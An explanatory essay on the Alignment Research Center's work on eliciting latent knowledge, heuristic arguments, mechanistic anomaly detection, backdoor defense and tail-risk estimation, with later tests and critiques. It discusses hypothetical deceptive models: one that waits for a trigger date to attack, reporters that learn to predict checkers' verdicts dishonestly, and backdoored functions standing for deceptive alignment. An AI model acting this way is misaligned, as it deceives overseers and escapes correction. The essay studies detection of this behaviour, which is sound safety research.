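A reader objected that this advice would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years exploring with no particular theory to test. He later puzzled for about a year and a half over why species change, and made little progress until the answer came to him in a carriage. The reader accepted that Xu was describing one kind of research but worried that people would take it as general advice. That worry seems fair, because Xu's routine is good at showing what is wrong with an idea but helps less when the field needs a new question.

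### Is the worst case worth solving?

The main objection to this work is the common one that ARC is too strict, since real models may never behave like the ones the breaker imagines. Real models almost certainly don't reason with a single tidy Bayes net, and training a reporter on easy questions might be enough in practice to make it honest.

Christiano and colleagues accepted that the bad cases might never arise. But they feared that a method that works on AI of about human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They expected real models to be messier than Bayes nets, and didn't see why the mess would make honesty easier. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, since researchers can use greatly simplified examples instead of messy real ones. And even if nobody finds a solution, experimenters can learn what to watch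 for by seeing where the best methods break.

This is a good case for having some people do worst-case research, but a weaker one for rejecting a method because it fails in the worst case. The authors didn't argue for that, and they expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had found counterexamples to.

### ELK since the contest

ARC moved on to heuristic arguments, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. It then turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for a different reason than in training.

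In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a version of the report's main worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. They showed that truthful and honest answers coincide for a capable enough model with enough information, so rewarding true answers might seem enough to produce honesty.

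But suppose the people or systems checking the answers make no mistakes in training, though they would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that do perfectly in training, it may produce one that predicts the checker's verdict. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct labels to spot faulty code may learn to identify either faulty code or code the engineer would call faulty, and the two differ only when the faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result is worse if the checkers do make mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, because every model that does perfectly by their standards is then dishonest.

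The first result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, as ARC had told entrants to do in 2022. On the other hand, the theorem shows that behaviour alone isn't enough even in an easier setting. Friedl and colleagues assumed that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and ARC thought much of the difficulty came from cases where they don't.

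Experimenters have been working on ways to look inside models. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people usually find out what a model has learned by asking it in some form. A 2025 paper on "activation oracles", which Friedl and colleagues cite among methods for predicting a model's beliefs, instead trained language models to explain a network's internal activity. Such an explainer is very similar to ARC's reporter and may have the same weakness, since developers can check its explanations only when they can find out the answer another way. Friedl and colleagues asked for experiments on models with hidden knowledge to stress-test methods like this, and for studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

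## What did he and his co-authors do on heuristic arguments, and how has it fared?

The ELK work left ARC with the problem of distinguishing two reporters that give the same answers in training for different reasons. This required an exact account of what a reason is. A mathematical proof could provide one, but proofs about systems as messy as large neural networks are usually infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed looking for something weaker than a proof.

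### Guessing without a proof

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many when the paper came out, but there is good reason to expect it. A random number below *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *x* and *x* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln *N*)². That gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs below *N*, which grows without limit. Known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

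The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes *one* apart, because it ignores the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So an argument of this kind is only good until somebody notices a connection it left out. The authors treat two things as unrelated until they find a relation, a rule they call the presumption of independence but don't claim to have invented. After sampling Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the problems, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously.

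A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that would apply the rule automatically. It takes a precisely defined quantity and heuristic arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It does this even when given no arguments, whereas a proof checker needs a valid proof before it can confirm a statement.

Suppose *A* and *B* are each true half the time. With no arguments, the estimate for "*A* and *B*" should be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If somebody then supplies an argument that *A* always equals *B*, the estimate should rise to 1/2. In general, the correction is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

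E[*AB*] = E[*A*] E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*)

Here that is 1/4 + 1/4.

It is easy to write a bad estimator, such as one that takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anyone can prove. If nobody could prove anything about *A* or *B*, it would give 1/2 for each of "*A* and *B*", "only *A*", "only *B*" and "neither". These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the four must be true.

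Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that would rule this out. For example, estimates should add up correctly, proofs should count as arguments, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. They left open the problem of finding an estimator that allows sensible uses of the presumption of independence but not spurious arguments.

In July 2023 Xu explained to Filan how this might work on a neural network. You start by assuming that everything inside the network is unrelated and pass the averages from layer to layer. This is probably quite accurate if the network's parameters are random. It soon goes wrong in other networks, because when a number averages zero, it gives an average of zero for the number's square, and the square of anything that varies has a positive average. Heuristic arguments would then add the missing variances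 and correlations.

Filan asked why ARC didn't use maximum entropy, a standard method that picks the most uncertain probability distribution consistent with the known facts. Xu replied that adding a useless component to a circuit could distort the method's estimates. If the new component only computes "*A* and *B*", maximising uncertainty about its output changes your estimates of *A* and *B*. He thought that calculating something from your premises shouldn't make you revise them.

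### Catching a model that changes its reasons

Xu mainly wanted to use heuristic arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection. He hoped to detect unusual reasoning in a model without knowing what was wrong with it, much as a factory can reject widgets with unusual measurements without knowing the defect.

The AI that waits for day 50 to attack checks the date every day. Any explanation of why it behaved well in training has to include that check and the fact that it always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer covers what the model is doing. A detector can flag this without anybody knowing what the model will do next.

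More generally, the detector looks for an argument that explains 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour during training but doesn't explain the new output. If one exists, the new output depends on something that hardly affected the model's behaviour in training.

Filan objected that harmless new situations would also set off the detector. For example, an AI running the Russian military during the brief revolt of 2023 would have had to think about a problem it had never met. You could say that its reasoning was unchanged at some very general level, but at that level the reasoning of an AI that always waits until it can take over is also unchanged on the day it does.

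Xu called this an "extremely valid objection" and gave several replies. A model that handles new cases by its old methods shouldn't count as anomalous. If the world changes slowly, people can also inspect whatever the detector flags and add the harmless cases to an approved list. With a million training examples, false alarms should then occur roughly once in a million cases. But this doesn't help an AI that must quickly do something very unusual, such as deflecting a meteor.

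For such cases he wanted to narrow what the detector checks. In the diamond vault from the ELK report, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it can be in the vault for any reason. It would be fine for the AI to have to beat the devil at chess to save the diamond (Filan's example), as long as the camera shows a diamond because there is one.

To make this more exact, Xu imagined a camera and a scale that both detect a diamond, which is present half the time in training. Both sensors are on 50% of the time because the diamond sets off both. If they were independent, both would be on only 25% of the time. An explanation of the training data therefore has to include the diamond, but it can leave out the very rare cases where both sensors malfunction at once.

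Now a robber comes, and the AI has five levers that cost $1 each. The first three together build a wall. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth the other. Faking both readings costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will find the fake. But the explanation from training can leave out two simultaneous faults, so the detector flags the fake. It accepts the wall, even though the wall is new, because the diamond still sets off both sensors.

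This answer is clever, but it is still more a research goal than a method. Xu was deliberately making unrealistic assumptions about how networks are organised, and he admitted that he didn't really know what he meant by a mechanism. Filan also pointed out that a helpful AI might change how the sensor readings relate to each other by improving the sensors or the health of the people watching them. Xu suggested making such changes slowly and retraining the AI after each one, but he mostly considered the problem out of scope for now. His strongest hope was that anomaly detection would handle both deceptive alignment and ELK, but he thought the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing".

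### Arguments picked to mislead

If an estimator takes account of every valid argument it is given, someone can mislead it by choosing which arguments to supply. Suppose it has to estimate the sum of a long series whose terms are positive or negative in no apparent pattern, so its first guess is zero. If someone then reveals only positive terms, the estimate keeps rising even though everything they reveal is true.

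One remedy is to have a second person look for arguments on the other side. Xu told Filan that this fails when arguments on one side are much easier to find. He preferred to give the estimator a record of the whole search. If the searcher looked at four terms, found two positive and two negative, and reported only the positive ones, the estimator would still get all four from the record. Nobody knows a term's sign before looking, so if the default guesses are right on average, a search can't systematically push the estimate one way.

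That seems right as long as the record is complete. But ARC might well need a powerful AI to do the searching, and Filan worried about relying on that AI to build the tool that checks whether AIs are trustworthy. Xu said it wasn't very clear how this would turn out.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which Xu wrote with Christiano, Hilton, Andrea Lincoln and Eric Neyman, develops the closely related principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. A random digit averages 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. The true total is 78, but before looking at any digit, the estimator's best guess of its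 next estimate should be 90, because if it expected a higher estimate, it should already have raised the current one.

In symbols, if *G*(*Y* | Π) is the estimate of *Y* given the arguments Π, and Π′ is some subset of those arguments, then:

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′)

But a program could satisfy this by treating questions about its own output as a special case, so the authors also tried requiring zero average error over a range of expressions. They proved that even a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard to compute for one apparently simple problem, estimating the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. They conjectured that other accurate estimators would be intractable too.

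### Backdoors and rare disasters

Xu's other work in 2024 was on problems that ARC could state more exactly. He wrote *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* with Christiano, Hilton and Victor Lecomte. The authors are in alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show who did what. The paper defines a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that outputs 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
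2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

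With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the available functions are. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and takes a majority vote. Small samples usually miss the inputs that the attacker changed, so the vote shows what the original function would have done.

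A defender with limited time can still win if there is a fast way to learn the functions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for circuits in general, because the attacker can scramble the program to hide the change.

Defence is sometimes much easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at an answer. A random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given answer 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an answer at least that deep, so the defender can count the tests an input goes through and flag it if there are too many.

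The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) explains why this matters to ARC. The original function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a sign that training is over. The analogy fails at the trigger, because a deceptive model would work out for itself when to misbehave. Retraining and voting is a doubtful defence, since training may have produced the deception. ARC had more hope for defences based on how a model computes its answer, like the decision-tree method, but had few examples of them. It also noted that developers can watch the whole training process, which might reveal even a well-hidden backdoor.

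A week later, the Alignment Research Center published *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), Xu's essay on joint research with seven colleagues. In it, Xu considers an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic, and discusses how to estimate the chance that it will, even if nobody can find an input that makes it do so. One way is the multiplication that the visiting physicist described, using the presumption of independence in place of proof that the conditions are unrelated.

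This could help with deception because even a very careful deceptive model will occasionally misjudge whether it is in training. Its chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore be tiny but still much higher than an honest model's. One method in the essay approximates each layer's activity with bell curves and carries them through to the output.

Xu acknowledged that these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. Importance sampling is an existing technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the rare event. The methods also need a program that reliably recognises catastrophic suggestions, which ARC didn't know how to build. Wu and Hilton (2024) continued the work without Xu in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which studied small language models. They argued that strong worst-case guarantees would need new methods.

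### How others have tested and criticised it

The most direct tests of anomaly detection came from the research group EleutherAI. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy Alice-type questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob-type questions among harder ones with new names.

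They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random Bob-type case as more suspicious than a random Alice-type one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector, given unlabelled test questions in advance | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best detector without them | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Average detector, addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Average detector, city populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
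| Average detector, sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on Llama most performed close to chance on every other task. Some of these failures occurred because Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on a few tasks. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still failed there. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique may be useful when little is at stake but isn't ready for high-stakes use.

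*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier post by EleutherAI's interpretability team, reported that methods that traced what affected a model's output didn't consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at its internal activity. Xu had told Filan that existing methods already did well on easy tests, which made progress hard to measure. None of these detectors used heuristic arguments in ARC's sense, so the results are stronger evidence against the practical technique than against Xu's theory. ARC had no version of the theory that anyone could test this way.

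The most informed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and was one of Xu's seven collaborators on tail risk. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi recalled volunteering to write up ARC's plans but never managing to put them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who "had the fullest vision of the overall agenda". By the time he left, he was very sceptical that the agenda would work, though he thought it might produce some useful practical technique.

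One of Matolcsi's main objections is that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because that's how the name goes. An explanation of the model has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked", deception can go undetected. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts to accept, or how a search for explanations could identify the facts worth trying to explain. ARC supported the project and recommended the posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One ARC researcher replied that false alarms in anomaly detection were among the objections that worried them most.

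In a 2026 reply, a writer who mentions being back at ARC, evidently Christiano, said the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and to accept facts as given only when they concern the outside data. It would rather accept simple facts, such as which surname follows "Barack", than "this model is always nice", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, but the writer conceded that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps.

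In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) described the new plan in June, speaking for himself and not for ARC. ARC wants to track the structure that a model acquires in training, use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. ARC organises this work around the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture that for any network design, some method can estimate the behaviour of random networks of that design from their parameters at least as well as running them on sample inputs does. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when their parameters are random. This is progress on the problem Xu and his co-authors posed in 2022, but the models people worry about are trained, and the structure they acquire in training makes them hard to explain.

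Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection, Xu's main subject in 2023, as an "optional" ingredient. Estimating rare catastrophes, the subject of Xu's 2024 essay, is now central.

### The one-in-seven forecast

At the end of the 2023 interview, Xu gave a 1/7 chance that within about five years everything would work out roughly as ARC expected and be "super great". He had been giving that estimate for a while, so he corrected the period to "maybe four and a half years now", which ends around the start of 2028.

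The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* described the plan at the time in three steps: define what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a new case has the same explanation. It described finding explanations as the main technical risk. Xu told Filan that the hardest part would be defining heuristic arguments in a way that lets anyone find them.

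It is still the main risk. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano thought it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever a network does, but gave less than even odds that finding them is practical. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, a little below Xu's 14%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Christiano's deadline is the arrival of AI that makes ARC's researchers obsolete, and the plan has changed since 2023. Success on Xu's schedule looks unlikely, since about a year of his period is left and there is no method yet for explaining large trained networks. Christiano thought that if the new plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027.
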